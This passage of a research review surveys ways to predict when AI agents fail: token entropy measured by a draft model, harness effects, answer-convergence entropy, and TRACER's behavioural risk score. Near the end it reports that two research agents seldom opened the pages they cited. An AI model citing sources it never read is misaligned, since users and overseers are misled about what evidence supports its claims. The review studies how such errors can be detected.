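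|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Fails | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

The two means are identical, although the scripts differ in both phases. Subtracting the action's entropy from the reasoning's gives 0.7 for the script that runs and 1.1 for the one that fails, so a method that measures the phases separately can still distinguish the scripts. Copied text can make the mean misleading. If the agent pastes 200 tokens of an existing file into the failing script, at almost zero entropy, the mean for that step drops to about 0.33 and the failing script looks safer than the one that runs.

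Many closed models don't return token probabilities, so Grotov and Malykh calculate the entropies in their study with a second model. This small open model, Qwen3-4B, reads what the agent has written and computes how well it would have predicted each token. They call it a draft model, after a technique for speeding up generation in which a small model proposes tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them.

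For each token, the draft model provides the entropy of its prediction, the surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the agent's token), and the gap in log-probability between its own first choice and the agent's token. Eight statistics, such as the mean, maximum and trend, summarise each measure over the last three steps, separately for reasoning and action. A logistic regression combines these 48 numbers and the lengths of the two phases into a score for how likely the next tool call is to run without an error.

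These are the results for Qwen3-Coder-480B on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems:

| Method | Uses the agent's own probabilities | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | No | 0.57 |
| Draft model without extra training | No | 0.61 |
| Mean log-probability of the whole run | Yes | 0.65 |
| Trained draft model, phases pooled | No | 0.71 |
| Trained draft model, phases separate | No | 0.76–0.77 |
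| HTC, an earlier method with many features | Yes | 0.82 |

Separating the phases added 5 or 6 points. But HTC, the best method in the comparison, doesn't separate them, so access to the agent's own probabilities may matter more. A version of HTC with separate phases might do even better, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Training the draft model on the agent's earlier runs also helped. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older closed model, the AUROC was 0.60 without this training, 0.69 after training on Qwen's runs and 0.76 after training on Claude's own. An open model can therefore substitute for a closed one to some extent, even when trained only on another agent's runs.

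Grotov and Malykh then blocked calls when the score fell below a threshold and had the agent plan again. On SWE-Bench Verified, the share of calls that failed fell from 21% to 15%, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens. On DA-Code, a set of data-analysis tasks, the share fell from 14% to 6%, and the agent used 19% fewer tokens. But the agent didn't complete more tasks. Its success rate went from 49% to 44% on SWE-Bench Verified and from 64% to 63% on DA-Code. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 5-point fall could be chance.

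The gate may have blocked too many working calls, which could be part of the explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, it blocked 72% of the failing calls and had a false-veto rate of 14%. If that rate is the share of working calls it blocked, then out of 1,000 calls it would block 151 of the 210 that would fail and 111 of the 790 that would work. About 42% of its vetoes would then be mistakes. The same calculation gives 59% for DA-Code, where failures were rarer.

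### The same model under different software

The relation between entropy and error can also change with the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and selects what goes back into its context. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) compared Gemma-4-31B without a harness and with three different ones on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images.

With no harness and under OpenCode, many of the wrong runs were long and had low entropy. Under ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher average entropy than right ones. Under OpenClaw, the two groups largely overlapped. Reviewing only high-entropy runs would be a reasonable rule for a developer who had tested the model under ZeroClaw, but it would miss many of the wrong runs under OpenCode, even though the model's weights were identical.

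The number of tool calls also mattered. Under OpenCode, the entropy of wrong runs peaked at around four calls, and among runs with six or more calls, correct runs had higher entropy than wrong ones. A developer would need to recheck any entropy threshold after changing the harness, and perhaps after giving the agent more searches.

The cause of the reversal is unclear. Repetition could explain it, since repeated text is long and predictable, but the evidence doesn't fully match. On another set of questions, a labelling model found repetitive cycles in 33% of Gemma's wrong runs under ZeroClaw and only 19% under OpenCode.

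Entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. A drop in entropy after a research agent reads a page is therefore weak evidence that it read the page correctly.

The comparison between harnesses relies on plots of individual runs, which show the direction of the difference but not how many errors an entropy threshold would catch. Zhou and colleagues also computed entropy over only the most probable tokens the system had recorded, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one, so their values aren't directly comparable with entropies over the full vocabulary.

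### Whether the answer settles

Another approach measures whether the model is converging on an answer, regardless of how each step is worded. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, cut off solutions to mathematics problems after each step and had the model finish them five times from each cutoff. The score is the entropy of the five final answers, so it is closer to semantic entropy than to token entropy.

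If three of the five answers are 12, one is 14 and one is 20, the entropy is 0.95 nats. It is 0.50 if four agree and zero if all five do. A solution whose entropy goes 0.95, 0.50, 0 moves steadily toward agreement. If the entropy instead goes 0.50, 0.95, 0, the answers still end in full agreement, but only after a step that made them disagree more.

Zhao's main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 300 school mathematics problems. When the entropy never rose, 68.8% of the final answers were right, compared with 46.8% when it rose at least once. The total size of the fall didn't predict correctness. (A flat line counts as never rising, so the first group includes problems on which the model agreed with itself from the start.)

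The 22-point gap may be high, since three repeats with different random seeds gave gaps of 5 to 14 points. But the gap was 33 points on a harder set of mathematics problems and 35 for another 7-billion-parameter model. The rule has an AUROC of only 0.59 for detecting wrong answers on the original 300 problems. Generating three complete solutions to each problem and keeping the problems on which they agreed most was slightly more accurate (70.6% compared with 68.8%, keeping the same share of problems) and used about half as many tokens.

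Zhao also reports that token probabilities became less well calibrated over the course of a solution. The calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, grew from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. These figures come only from the small Qwen model and the 300 school problems.

They don't necessarily show that the probabilities got worse. Zhao's formula for turning them into confidence gave every problem a value between 0.80 and 0.82 at the first step, and the average hardly changed later. Since 63% of the answers were right, the error at the first step is roughly 0.81 − 0.63 = 0.18. At most 42 problems had solutions long enough to include an eighth step, and the error of 0.312 at that step implies that the model got about half of them right. The calibration error could therefore have grown simply because problems with longer solutions are harder.

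### Signals from the agent's behaviour

An agent's log can show problems that its probabilities don't, such as four nearly identical searches. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 monitor GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. By the end, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1.

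Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, combine token probabilities with behaviour in one formula, designed for agents that use tools while talking to a customer. It has four parts:

- **Surprise** is the average surprisal of the words in a turn, leaving out common words, very predictable tokens and numbers.
- **Repetition** is high when a turn closely resembles one of the agent's recent turns in both meaning and wording.
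- **Mismatch** measures how far the result of a tool call differs in meaning from the call itself.
- **Coordination gap** measures how far the user's reply differs in meaning from the agent's previous message.

The last three have adjustable weights, and the risk of a step is the largest of the parts that apply to it:

step risk = max(surprise, α × repetition, β × mismatch, γ × coordination gap)

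Suppose an agent's step scores 0.2 for surprise, 0.9 for repetition and 0.3 for mismatch, with all weights set to 1. Its risk is the highest of the three, 0.9, rather than their average, 0.47. The risk of the whole run combines its worst step with the average of its worst few, so a bad step still raises the run's risk when most of the other steps are ordinary.

Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using three older models from Google and OpenAI. TRACER predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.65 for normalised entropy. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and company, TRACER scored 0.73 and normalised entropy 0.57. The paper's headline gain of up to 37.1% is a relative increase over the best competing score, from 0.54 to 0.74.

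The behavioural signals probably account for much of this gain, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. TRACER also filters the tokens and concentrates on the worst steps, and Tayebati and colleagues didn't test its surprise score alone with those changes. Adding the four parts together instead of taking the largest gave an average of 0.70, so taking the largest explains only a little of the gain.

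TRACER also seems to give early warnings. In 97% of the failed runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the shop tasks, it raised an alarm within the first fifth of the run. But this figure counts only failed runs, so a detector that raised an alarm at the start of every run would score 100%.

### From task success to citations

Each of these studies measures success at a task, whether that is running a command, answering correctly or solving a customer's problem. None tests whether a citation supports its sentence, and an answer can be correct even if its citation doesn't support it.

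A gate like Grotov and Malykh's learns from error messages, but when a research agent opens a page, the call succeeds whether or not the page contains the evidence. Before these methods could check citations, someone would have to label a sample of claim-citation pairs. The draft model could then separately score the reasoning before a sentence, the sentence and the link. The link would probably be the least informative, since an agent can copy it correctly without understanding the page.

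TRACER's formula would transfer poorly as it stands. It leaves out numbers, so a wrong year or percentage would add nothing to its surprise score. Its mismatch score depends on how similar whole texts are in meaning, and a page reporting that Marrowby's leaks rose is very similar to a query asking whether they fell.

Whether an agent ever opened the page it cites may be the simplest behavioural signal for citations. Two of the agents that Singha Roy and colleagues studied seldom opened the pages they cited. A program can check this from the log without token probabilities, and the result means the same thing under every model and harness that keeps such a log.
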